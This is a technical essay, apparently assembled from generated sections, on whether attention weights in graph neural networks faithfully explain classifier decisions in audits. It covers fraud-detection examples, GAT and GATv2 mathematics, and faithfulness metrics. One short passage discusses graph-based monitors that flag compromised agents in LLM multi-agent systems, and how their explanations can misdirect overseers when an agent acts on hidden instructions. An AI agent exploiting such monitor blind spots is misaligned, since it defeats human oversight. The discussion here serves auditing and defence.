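# Attention weights from graph classifiers as explanations in AI audits

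## Graph classifiers, attention weights and what an audit asks of them

A graph classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and assigns a class to the whole graph or to its nodes. The nodes and edges might be accounts and transfers in a payment network, or atoms and bonds in a molecule. Many graph classifiers compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each node or edge counts when the model combines information from several of them. Because each weight belongs to a node or edge, a developer can colour the graph by weight, and people often present the resulting map as the reason for a decision. An auditor who receives such a map needs to know whether the coloured parts had much effect on the decision.

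### A small graph

Five bank accounts are enough to show how these models work. Each account carries one number, the count of earlier fraud reports against it.

| Account | Earlier fraud reports | Has paid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | nobody |
| B | 2 | A |
| C | 1 | A |
| D | 0 | A |
| E | 3 | D |

Node classification labels each account separately, for instance by whether A is passing on criminal money, while graph classification gives the whole network one label, such as whether the five accounts form a laundering ring.

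Both kinds of model usually rely on message passing. Every node starts with a vector, a list of numbers that describes it (here a list of length one), and in each layer every node updates its vector from those of its neighbours. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, write the step for a node $u$ in layer $\ell$ as

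$$h_u^{\ell} = \text{update}\left(h_u^{\ell-1},\ \text{aggr}\{h_v^{\ell-1} : v \in N(u)\}\right)$$

Here $N(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$, aggr is a function, such as a mean, that ignores their order, and update is a function the model learns in training. If an account's neighbours are the accounts that paid it, A's vector reflects B, C and D after one layer. E is two steps away, so its three fraud reports affect A's vector only after a second layer, through D.

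For node classification, an output layer turns each node's final vector into class probabilities. Graph classification also needs a readout, a step that combines all the node vectors into one vector for the graph. *Attention-based graph neural networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists averages, sums and maxima among the usual readouts.

### The graph attention layer

A plain mean gives all of A's neighbours equal shares in its new vector. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaced the equal shares with learned ones. Their layer, the graph attention network or GAT, first computes a raw score for each neighbour $j$ of node $i$:

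$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{a}^{\top}[\mathbf{W}h_i \,\|\, \mathbf{W}h_j]\right)$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ and the vector $\mathbf{a}$ hold numbers that the model learns, the sign $\|$ means that one vector follows the other in a longer list, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones. A softmax then turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1 over the neighbourhood, which in this design includes the node itself:

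$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The node's new vector is the weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed vectors, followed by a nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij}\, \mathbf{W}h_j\Big)$$

Suppose training has produced simple settings: $\mathbf{W} = 1$, $\mathbf{a} = (1, 1)$, and a $\sigma$ that leaves positive numbers unchanged. The raw scores for A's neighbourhood are then 0 for A itself, 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for D. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.08, 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08, and A's new value is 1.45. Equal weights would have given 0.75. If the output layer flags every account with a value above 1, A is flagged only because the weights are unequal. An attention map typically shows weights like the 0.61 on B's payment.

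Real models produce many attention weights for each edge. Veličković and colleagues ran several copies of the mechanism, called heads, side by side, each with its own $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{a}$, and they stacked layers. Stacking alone makes the weights harder to interpret. In a second layer with the same settings, D's value rises from 0 to 2.86 because D has taken in E's three reports, and the weight on D's payment to A rises from 0.08 to 0.55. Someone who looked only at the second layer would see D, an account with a clean record, as the main influence on A, when most of what came through D was E's record. In *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, Miao, Liu and Li (2022) criticize GAT in general for learning multiple weights for every edge, and say that combining them into one selection of relevant parts is "far from trivial".

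Veličković and colleagues themselves were modest on the point. They wrote that analysing the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", and cited machine translation as a precedent. Many later systems use GATv2, a revision by Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, which changes only the raw score:

$$e_{ij} = \mathbf{a}^{\top}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\right)$$

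With the new order of operations, two nodes can rank the same neighbours differently, which the original score does not allow.

### Three places where attention can sit

The GAT layer computes neighbour attention, dividing weight across a node's neighbourhood during message passing. Graph transformers, a later family, do much the same but treat the whole graph as the neighbourhood.

Attention can also sit in the readout, where it weights nodes instead of edges. This is called attention pooling, and the model multiplies each node's vector by a weight before combining the vectors. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, write it as $Z_i = \alpha_i X_i$, with the weights summing to 1 over all nodes, and their model drops every node whose weight falls below a threshold. A softmax over the five fraud counts would give E a weight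 of 0.62, B 0.23, C 0.08, and A and D 0.03 each. With a threshold of 0.05, the model would drop A and D before classifying the network. *Gated Graph Sequence Neural Networks* (2015) describes an early related method, in which a soft gate scores each node's relevance to a graph-level output.

Knyazev and colleagues see pooling at the input layer as more interpretable, since the network's output then depends only on the nodes it kept. But if message passing comes before pooling, D's vector already contains E's reports, and a high weight on D no longer means that D's own record affected the output.

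The remaining position is the edge gate, a learned score between 0 and 1 that controls whether an edge reaches the classifier. In GSAT, a model by Miao and colleagues, a small network computes this score, $p$, from the vectors of the edge's two end nodes. During training the model keeps the edge with probability $p$ and drops it otherwise, so a payment with a gate of 0.1 is present in about one pass in ten. The training objective also penalises information that gets through, which leaves the gates noisy except where an edge helps to predict the label. The edges whose scores approach 1 form the explanation. A softmax can raise B's weight only by lowering another weight, but gates have no fixed total, so all four payments in the small graph could have gates near 1, or none of them could.

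The three positions need different checks. For neighbour attention, an audit needs to check whether a weight from the middle of the computation is a good guide to the output. For attention pooling, it needs to check whether a node's final vector still represents that node. Edge gates seem much better placed to provide an explanation because they control what the classifier receives. An audit still needs to check whether the gate blocks the edges it scores low, and whether the edges it lets through are evidence for the label or merely a signal of it.

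### What makes an explanation a good one

In this literature, an explanation of a graph classifier's decision is usually a set of edges, nodes or node features from the input graph that someone claims mattered. An attention map becomes an explanation when a reader takes the highly weighted parts to be the important ones.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A map that highlights B's payment to A is plausible, because an investigator would expect money from a twice-reported account to look suspicious. If a different classifier ignored the reports and flagged any account with three or more payers, the same map would still convince the investigator, but it would be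 unfaithful, since D's payment counted exactly as much as B's. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that if the judge believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

They conclude that human judgement of an explanation should not be used to test its faithfulness, because it measures only plausibility. Labels in which people have marked the "right" evidence should not be used either, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

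Testing what the model used means changing the graph and watching the output. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction holds when everything outside the explanation changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation itself changes. In the one-layer GAT above, A's value is 1.45, and a value above 1 is flagged. Suppose the explanation is B's payment. Deleting the payments from C and D raises A's value to 1.76, so A is still flagged. Deleting only B's payment lowers the value to 0.58, so A is no longer flagged. B's payment is therefore both sufficient and necessary on these tests. If C had two reports as well, B's payment would still be sufficient but no longer necessary, because C's payment would keep A's value at 1.57 after B's was deleted.

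*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) bases sufficiency and necessity on logic, where S is sufficient for N if S implies N, and measures them with the "probability of sufficiency" and "probability of necessity" from causal inference. Azzolin and colleagues define strict versions. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the output, strictly necessary if every change to the explanation alters the output, and strictly faithful if it is both. Few explanations meet these conditions. Connecting six more payers with clean records to A lowers its value to 0.97 and removes the flag even though B's payment is unchanged, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient. It is not strictly necessary either, because the flag stays when B's reports rise from two to three.

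Practical metrics therefore average over a limited set of changes. In the notation of Azzolin and colleagues, slightly simplified, for an explanation $R$ of a decision on graph $G$,

$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}[\Delta(G, G')], \qquad \text{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}[\Delta(G, G')]$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the class probabilities move, $p_R$ generates altered graphs that keep $R$, and $p_C$ generates altered graphs that keep everything except $R$. A good explanation has a small first number and a large second one. Azzolin and colleagues rescale both so that higher is better and take their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two, as the degree of faithfulness. The two goals pull against each other, because a larger explanation tends to gain sufficiency and lose necessity. An explanation that covers the entire graph is trivially sufficient and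 tells the auditor nothing.

The choice of changes affects the result. C's payment carries the second-highest attention weight in A's neighbourhood, 0.22. Setting C's reports to zero lowers A's value from 1.45 to 1.42, which suggests that C was mild evidence for the flag. Deleting the payment instead raises the value from 1.45 to 1.57, because C's attention weight then goes mostly to B. Both are reasonable ways to "remove" C, but they change A's value in opposite directions. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a faithfulness score without knowing which changes were used to compute it.

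Faithfulness can still serve as a standard if it is treated as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation method will be faithful everywhere, because any explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs. They propose assessing how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. This is also more useful to an auditor, because an audit concerns a particular model and often a particular decision.

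### Auditing a classifier and auditing with one

Often the graph classifier is itself the system under audit. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes that fraud and anti-money-laundering controls are subject to compliance rules that require auditable decisions, which limits how freely a firm can deploy an opaque model. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) built a set of GATv2 models for this setting, using a synthetic benchmark of 518,573 accounts and about 4.5 million transfers. Their models label transfers instead of accounts, but the attention layers are the same. Drug screening offers similar cases. In *AI-powered IC50 prediction for p53 inhibitors drug-target interaction*, El-Masry, Monem and colleagues (2025) stack graph attention layers on simpler ones to predict how strongly a compound inhibits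 its target, and they present the combination as both more interpretable and more accurate. A compliance officer who asks why such a model flagged a transfer is asking about the model, and a faithful explanation answers that question.

It is easy to confuse how well an explanation matches known laundering with how faithfully it describes the model. Shahbazi and colleagues compared explanations with the laundering patterns documented for the benchmark. GNNExplainer, a separate tool that searches a trained model's input for the subgraph that most affects the prediction, reached a mean Jaccard overlap of 21.4% with the documented patterns (the edges in both sets as a share of the edges in either). The attention-weight and random-choice baselines reached 1.0%. Attention weights therefore did poorly as a guide for investigators, but the result is less clear as a test of faithfulness. The best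 classifier had an area under the precision-recall curve of about 65%, where a perfect one would score 100%, so it had not simply learned the documented patterns, and a faithful explanation of what it did use might overlap little with them.

Miao and colleagues' standard example has the same ambiguity. The hydroxyl group, an oxygen bound to a hydrogen, often makes a molecule soluble in water, and they count it as the part of the graph that most indicates the label. A chemist wants to find that group because it explains solubility, but an auditor should care about it only if the classifier relied on it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues more generally that the right way to compute scores that divide a prediction among its input features depends on the application, because some methods suit the study of the model and others the study of the data.

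The gap widens when the graph classifier is used to audit another AI system. Developers have begun to train classifiers on records of AI agents that work together, with agents as nodes and messages as edges. *G-Safeguard* (2025) assigns each agent a probability that it is under attack, and *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that operators need to understand why a detector flagged an agent.

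Suppose the five nodes of the small graph are agents, the edges are messages, and the classifier flags A as compromised, with B's message given as the explanation. An auditor can delete that message from the record and rerun the classifier. If the classifier no longer flags A, the message was necessary for the flag. But this test leaves A's recorded behaviour unchanged. To learn whether B's message caused that behaviour, someone has to rerun A without the message. A may have misbehaved because of an instruction in its own settings that was never in the record, while B's message merely resembled messages that accompanied attacks in the training data. The explanation would then be faithful to the classifier, but an auditor who relied on it would investigate B instead of A.

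Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that reliability and faithfulness together cannot establish a claim about mechanism, even if both are perfect. Reliability shows that a model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness shows that an explanation matches the model, but neither check examines how the phenomenon itself works. Support for a claim about mechanism has to come from elsewhere, for example from independent theory or from experiments on the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that, for prediction alone, a good record is reason enough to believe the output. Their argument is about science, but it applies to monitoring with little change. A monitor that has proved accurate may therefore justify isolating agent A while people investigate, even though its explanation does not establish why A acted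 as it did.

### The dispute over attention

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued from experiments on text models that attention weights often disagree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can produce the same prediction. It concluded that nobody should present the weights as the reasons for a prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that whether they explain a prediction depends on what one means by explanation. It added that the weights come from a trained part of the model, so a fair test cannot replace them as if they were independent of the rest.

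Researchers still dispute how much of this holds for graph classifiers. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) reports a consensus that the weights of GAT-style models are unreliable as faithful attributions, while *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026), from a month earlier, describes the matter as debated and recommends care. Both rely heavily on studies of text models. The models that Jain and Wallace tested applied attention once, to the words of a passage, just before the output, whereas a graph attention network applies it in every layer, over overlapping neighbourhoods, and passes the results to the next layer.

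## What the mathematics of graph attention lets a weight mean

A graph attention layer sums terms of the form $\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{W}h_j$, but an attention map shows only the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, not the neighbour's transformed vector $\mathbf{W}h_j$. Much of what a weight can mean follows from this sum and from the softmax that produces the weight, so it can be worked out without training or testing a model.

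### Weight and contribution

Suppose a node has two neighbours and the vectors are one-dimensional. One neighbour has weight 0.9 and transformed value 0.1, so it adds 0.09 to the sum. The other has weight 0.1 and transformed value 5, so it adds 0.5. A map of the attention weights would show the first neighbour as nine times as important as the second, although the second supplies about 85% of the total.

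Attention weights also don't show whether a neighbour counted for or against a class, because a softmax produces only positive numbers. The direction depends on the neighbour's vector and on the layers that follow. If two neighbours have equal weights and values of 2 and −2, one pushes the node towards a flag and the other pushes it away, but both get the same colour on the map.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a study of transformers, proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. For a graph attention layer, this length would be $\|\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{W}h_j\|$. It gives the right answer in the example with 0.9 and 0.1. But a length, like an attention weight, is never negative, so the problem of sign remains, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel.

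Deletion tests add a complication, since the softmax redistributes the deleted edge's weight. In the two-neighbour example, deleting the neighbour with weight 0.9 raises the sum from 0.59 to 5, while deleting the other lowers it to 0.1. The neighbour that added less makes the bigger difference when it is gone. For a single layer with one head, and writing $v_k$ for $\mathbf{W}h_k$, the change from deleting neighbour $k$ (before the nonlinear function) is

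$$\frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,\big(h_i' - v_k\big)$$

The effect of a deletion therefore depends on the weight and on how far the neighbour's value lies from the weighted average. A neighbour with a weight of 0.9 can disappear without any effect if its value equals that average. In the network of five bank accounts, the three payments to A come out like this:

| Payer | Attention weight | Amount added to A's value | Change in A's value after deleting the payment |
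|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.61 | 1.22 | −0.87 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.22 | +0.13 |
| D | 0.08 | 0 | +0.13 |

B ranks first in all three columns, but the columns differ on the other neighbours. D adds nothing to the sum, yet deleting its payment changes A's value as much as deleting C's, whose weight is almost three times as large. A weight has an exact but narrow meaning. If a neighbour's transformed value rose by one unit and every weight stayed the same, the sum would rise by that neighbour's weight, $\alpha$. In practice the weights usually change too, because the model computes them from the same vectors.

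Evidence from graph transformers suggests that a model's design affects whether it learns to avoid these cases by putting large weights on large, useful vectors. Bismuth (2026), in *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, looked for attention sinks, single nodes that draw a large share of all attention, in models that predict a numerical property of small molecules. Language models often form such a sink on a meaningless opening token. GraphGPS, a graph transformer that scores pairs of nodes with a dot product, formed sinks too. At the layer where the effect was strongest, about 42% of heads on average shared a node that received more than 0.3 of the attention. The model's error after removing all attention to the most-attended atom was 1.01 times its error after doing the same to a random atom. In a version with an extra artificial node connected to every atom, that node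 was sometimes the most attended. Its value vector was then about a tenth of the average length, so the product of weight and vector was small despite the large weight.

In GRIT, a graph transformer with a different scoring function, only about 9% of heads shared a sink. Removing attention to its most-attended atom left the error about twice as high as removing attention to a random one, though that ratio is imprecise (2.06 ± 0.79) and falls to 1.35 if the removed attention goes to the other atoms. When Bismuth replaced GRIT's scoring function with a dot product, the sink rate rose to 68%. The swap also made the model much less accurate, but GraphGPS with the artificial node matched GRIT's accuracy and still formed sinks six times as often. The comparison covers only one model of GRIT's type and only molecules. Still, an auditor who sees one dark node on a map from a dot-product graph transformer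 should suspect a sink before concluding that the node mattered.

### What softmax does to the numbers

Account D has a single payer, E. Some versions of graph attention exclude a node from its own neighbourhood. In those versions, E's payment to D gets a weight of exactly 1, whatever the two accounts contain and however the model was trained. If D is included in its own neighbourhood, the weight is 0.95. Either way, E's payment to D is the darkest edge on a map of the whole network, ahead of B's payment to A at 0.61, but in a one-layer model E's payment has no effect on whether A is flagged.

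The softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Raw scores of 0, 2, 1 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 10, 12, 11 and 10. So a neighbourhood in which every payer looks highly relevant can produce the same weights as one in which none does.

Neighbourhood size matters as well. The six extra payers with clean records that removed A's flag also lower the weight on B's payment, from 0.61 to 0.41. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general version. Suppose all raw scores lie between $m$ and $M$. The numerator of a softmax weight is then at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ terms in its denominator is at least $e^m$, so

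$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{n}\,e^{M-m}$$

The matching lower bound is $e^{m-M}/n$, so every weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as items are added. If the scores span a range of 3, the model cannot give any payer a weight above about 0.02 when an account has 1,000 payers, but it can give one payer 0.95 when there are only two. A weight of 0.02 may therefore be the largest possible in one neighbourhood and close to an equal share in another.

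Veličković and colleagues saw this happen in a small model with a single attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head put most of its weight on the right item, but as the sets grew beyond that size, the weights became more nearly equal. A fraud classifier trained on small networks and then run on large ones may well produce paler attention maps for the same reason.

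Multiplying each weight by the size of its neighbourhood turns it into a multiple of the equal share, which makes neighbourhoods more comparable. Bismuth reports peak attention in this form, at 2.6 times the equal share for GRIT and 6.9 times for GraphGPS. The correction still cannot show whether the receiving node had any influence on the output.

Symmetry also limits how much attention a node can receive. If the labelled graph gives a model no way to distinguish a node from $m-1$ others, all $m$ must receive the same attention on average, so none can receive more than $1/m$ of it. Bismuth proves this for models that do not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed, and finds the predicted even spread when passing rings of identical atoms through trained models. Real molecules seldom have enough symmetry for the limit to matter, but transaction networks might, for example when a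 launderer splits a sum among twenty new accounts with identical records. Those accounts could together decide the outcome while the attention on each falls below the auditor's threshold.

### One ranking for every node

In the original graph attention network there is a stronger restriction, which Brody and colleagues found in the formula for the raw score. The learned vector $\mathbf{a}$ multiplies two vectors placed end to end, so it splits into a part $\mathbf{a}_1$ for the receiving node $i$ and a part $\mathbf{a}_2$ for the neighbour $j$:

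$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(\mathbf{a}_1^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_i + \mathbf{a}_2^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_j\right)$$

The first term is the same for all of $i$'s neighbours, so their scores differ only in the second, $s_j = \mathbf{a}_2^{\top}\mathbf{W}h_j$, which does not involve $i$. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the highest $s_j$ gets the highest weight, whichever node is receiving. Brody and colleagues call this static attention, and contrast it with dynamic attention, in which any receiving node can give any neighbour the highest weight.

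The receiving node can still change how much the weights differ. Suppose two neighbours have $s_j$ of 2 and 1, and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. If the receiving node's own term is 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If its own term is −5, the scores become −0.6 and −0.8, and the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, which keeps the neighbours in the same order.

This means that each GAT head has one ranking of all the nodes in the graph, and each neighbourhood on the map shows only the part of that ranking that covers its own nodes. With the settings used for the five accounts, the head ranks them by number of fraud reports, which puts E first, then B, then C, with A and D tied. B comes first among A's payers because it has more reports than the other two. It would also come first among the payers of its landlord or its grocer, unless one of them had another customer with more fraud reports.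 A compliance officer who reads "the model focused on B's payment" as a finding about the relationship between A and B is mistaken, because a GAT head's ranking holds no information about relationships beyond which edges exist.

The restriction applies to each head and layer separately. Averaging over heads can produce different rankings for different nodes, since one head may be sharp where another is nearly flat. The ranking can also change between layers as the vectors change. An auditor with access to the model can compute $s_j$ for every node in each head, which describes a GAT layer's rankings more compactly and accurately than a set of neighbourhood maps.

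GATv2 avoids the restriction because it applies its nonlinear function to mixtures of the two nodes' features, so the score no longer depends on a simple sum of one term for each node. For example, let $\mathbf{W}$ produce two numbers, $h_i - h_j$ and $h_j - h_i$, and let $\mathbf{a} = (-1, -1)$. With the same LeakyReLU as above, the score is $-0.8\,|h_i - h_j|$, so every node gives most weight to the neighbour most like itself. An account without fraud reports would rank D ahead of B, and an account with two reports would rank B ahead of D, a combination that no GAT head can produce.

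Brody and colleagues tested the difference on a task they call dictionary lookup. Each graph has $k$ key nodes with a letter and a number, and $k$ query nodes with only a letter. Every query node is linked to all the key nodes, and the model must predict the number that goes with each query's letter, so each query has to pick out a different neighbour. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data for any $k$ they tried. With eight heads it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. In a case with ten keys, all ten queries attended mostly to the same key. GATv2 with a single head scored 100% on training and test graphs, even with 100 keys.

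The task is artificial, and Brody and colleagues accept that GAT is sufficient when some nodes are influential for all receiving nodes. The result is also about what the formula can express. A GATv2 map could reflect relationships between particular nodes, but a trained GATv2 model might still have learned a single ranking. An auditor would need to compare the model's rankings across receiving nodes to find out.

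### When the features are too noisy to tell neighbours apart

Even a flexible scoring function can use only the node vectors. In *Graph Attention Retrospective*, Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) studied when those vectors contain enough information for attention to separate useful neighbours from the rest. They used the contextual stochastic block model, a standard random model of a graph with node features. It assigns each of $n$ nodes to one of two classes by a coin toss. A node's features are a point $\mu$ for one class or $-\mu$ for the other, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p$ if they are in the same class and $q$ if they are in different classes. If $p$ is larger than $q$, good attention would keep the edges within a class and suppress the edges between classes.

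The outcome depends on the length of $\mu$ compared with $\sigma$. In what Fountoulakis and colleagues call the easy regime, $\|\mu\|$ grows faster than $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$, which is about the size of the largest noise among $n$ nodes, so noise doesn't push any node onto the other class's side. They construct a two-layer scoring function that, with high probability, perfectly separates same-class edges from different-class edges in this regime. When $p$ is larger than $q$, each of a node's roughly $np/2$ same-class neighbours gets an equal weight of about $2/(np)$, and its other neighbours get almost none. The layer then classifies every node correctly.

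GAT's own scoring function cannot do this because, as Brody and colleagues explained, it uses the same global ranking for every node. Nodes in each of the two classes need to rank their own class first, so they need different rankings.

However, the graph is unnecessary in the easy regime. Fountoulakis and colleagues show that a linear classifier using only a node's own features gets every label right there. They also show that a larger scaling factor in the same scoring function makes the layer follow each node's own features and ignore the graph. This version classifies perfectly in nearly the same conditions. So two very different attention patterns produce the same correct labels. Each may describe its own model accurately, but a clean map linking a node to its class is no evidence that the classifier needed those links.

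In the hard regime, $\|\mu\|$ is at most of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$. When $p$ is at least $q$, even the best rule for classifying edges by their endpoints' features misclassifies at least a fraction $2\Phi_c(\kappa)^2$ of the between-class edges, where $\kappa = \|\mu\|/\sigma$ and $\Phi_c(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $\kappa$. For $\kappa = 1$, this lower bound is 5%. The bound is loose. If $p$ equals $q$, the exact figure is about 27%, because the best rule checks whether the two nodes fall on the same side, and noise often puts one of them on the wrong side.

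For the original GAT scoring function, they prove that if $\kappa$, $\sigma$ and the learned parameters all stay below fixed limits, then for nearly every node, at least 90% of its neighbours in each class get a weight of the order of $1/|N_i|$, where $|N_i|$ is the size of the neighbourhood. The reasoning is similar to that for the softmax bound above. Most raw scores stay within a fixed range, so their numerators don't grow with the size of the graph, while the denominator adds up one such term for every neighbour. One weight can still be several times another, but in this regime the variation mostly follows noise in the features, so an explanation of why one neighbour got twice the weight of another is largely an explanation of noise.

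Neighbours can be important even when the attention map is flat. Equal weights turn the layer into an ordinary average, and averaging many noisy neighbours can be very informative when $p$ and $q$ differ clearly. The layer can also mislabel nodes when the map is correct. Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that, with an ideal attention function that identifies the type of every edge correctly, the layer still misclassifies some nodes if the features are noisy enough.

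*Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same random model to work out when attention improves on plain averaging. It defines structure noise as $(p+q)/(p-q)$ and feature noise as $\sigma/\mu$, and studies a simple function that scores a neighbour $t$ if its feature has the same sign as the receiving node's and $-t$ otherwise. A larger $t$ improves the signal-to-noise ratio when structure noise is high and feature noise is low, and worsens it in the opposite case. If noise has given a node's feature the wrong sign, the node gives its largest weights to neighbours with that same sign, which reinforces the error. In a simulation with 3,000 nodes and noisy features, accuracy fell as $t$ rose. On three citation networks, trained GAT models beat plain averaging until enough noise was added to the features, and then fell behind.

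This is worse for a reader of maps than the flat weights of the hard regime, because a large $t$ produces high-contrast maps that are often wrong about which neighbours belong together. These maps are wrong about the data but not necessarily about the model, since the layer did combine the vectors in those proportions. Most of this theory concerns whether attention identifies neighbours of the right class, which is close to plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. It can help an auditor predict when a map will look sensible, but the auditor cannot directly infer from it whether the map is faithful.

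Later work has mostly refined this picture. The overview *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) repeats that weakly separated features lead to poorly learned attention. *Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms* (2026) uses a weighted version of the similarity score in the GATv2 example above to analyse two sources of unreliable attention: noise in all features and corruption of individual coordinates. That score adds up differences over all coordinates, so one badly corrupted coordinate can alone make a similar neighbour look distant.

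*Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) proves that a specially designed attention scheme predicts node values with less error than methods without attention on graphs that contain random false edges. The scheme splits each node's features into two blocks, uses one to decide which neighbours to keep, and averages the other block over those neighbours. The two blocks are separate measurements, so a weight computed from the first could not show what a neighbour contributed through the second, even in principle.

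Ma and colleagues also show that deeper models handle the hard regime better. If the early layers only average and the later ones use strong attention, a network can classify every node correctly with a signal smaller by a factor of about the cube root of $n$, provided that $p$ and $q$ differ enough. Averaging reduces the noise in the features until attention can distinguish them. The later weights are then sharp and mostly match the classes, but they apply to vectors that already combine features from many nodes.

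These theorems cover only the case of two classes, Gaussian features, and fairly dense graphs, and they mostly concern labels for nodes rather than whole graphs. Both Fountoulakis and colleagues and Ma and colleagues chose the scoring functions in their proofs by hand, so the positive results show what attention can do but don't establish which scoring functions training will produce. The negative result on sorting edges is more robust, since it holds for any function of the two nodes' features.

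### Attention beside gradients and perturbations

If weights leave out so much, an obvious alternative is an explanation method that works on the finished model. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compared the two mathematically for a text classifier simple enough to write down in full. The model has one attention layer with several heads, followed by a linear layer, and its output decides whether a review is positive. With one head, the output is

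$$f = W_\ell \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

where $v_t$ is the value vector of word $t$, a linear transformation $W_v$ of the word's input vector $e_t$, and $W_\ell$ is the final layer. A graph attention layer with a linear output has the same form, with neighbours in place of words.

Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input vector. For this model, Lopardo and colleagues find

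$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^{\top} W_\ell^{\top} + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big)\, W_k^{\top} q$$

where $q$ and $W_k$ are the query vector and the matrix used to compute the scores, and $d$ is the length of the query. The first term is the effect of changing the word's content while the weights stay fixed. The second comes from the shift in the weights, and it contains the same quantity as the deletion formula, the distance between a word's value and the weighted average. Both terms are multiples of $\alpha_t$, which helps to explain why gradients and attention weights often correlate to some extent in simple models. But both also include $W_\ell$, so the gradient can be negative, and it can be close to zero for a word with a large weight.

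They did the same for LIME, a popular method that removes random sets of words, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them. For a long document in which every word is different, the score that LIME gives to word $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, W_\ell\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t}\right)$$

where the quantities marked $h$ belong to the "unknown word" token that LIME puts in the word's place. This is essentially the word's contribution minus the contribution of its replacement. If the final layer cancels a word's value vector, so that $W_\ell v_t = 0$, the word's own term disappears however much attention it had. The formula also reveals a weakness of LIME, since the score depends on what the replacement token happens to contribute.

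In one sentiment classifier example, both attention-based scores (the mean and the maximum over heads) ranked "popular" as the most important word, and no other method did. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and perturbations give more valuable insights than attention weights. Their formulas support this to the extent that these two methods include parts of the model that attention weights leave out. The formulas do not show that either method is right in general, and they differ between the two methods.

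Gradients can also mislead, as the five accounts show. In the one-layer GAT, the gradient of A's value with respect to the payer's fraud reports is 0.95 for B, 0.12 for C and −0.04 for D. D's gradient is negative because a slight rise in its reports draws weight away from B, which lowers A's value more than the added reports raise it. But one whole extra report for D, the smallest change that could occur, would raise A's value by about 0.02. The gradient therefore has the wrong sign for a compliance officer who wants to know how another report would affect A, and the attention weight of 0.08 doesn't show the direction of the effect.

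The analysis covers a single layer without the nonlinear functions and skip connections of practical transformers, and the LIME result applies only to long documents. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the link between gradients and weights may not hold in deeper models, and that errors in their approximations could accumulate across layers. Graph classifiers usually have several layers, so the formulas are best used to identify what an attention map omits. Experiments are needed to determine how much those omissions matter in a trained model.

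## Experiments on text classifiers that began the dispute

Researchers first ran such experiments on text classifiers, and three papers from 2019 defined the dispute. In the basic model design shared by all three, an encoder turns each word of a passage into a vector called a hidden state, an attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and an output layer classifies the weighted sum. To present the weights as an explanation, a developer colours each word by the weight on its hidden state.

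### Correlation and substitution

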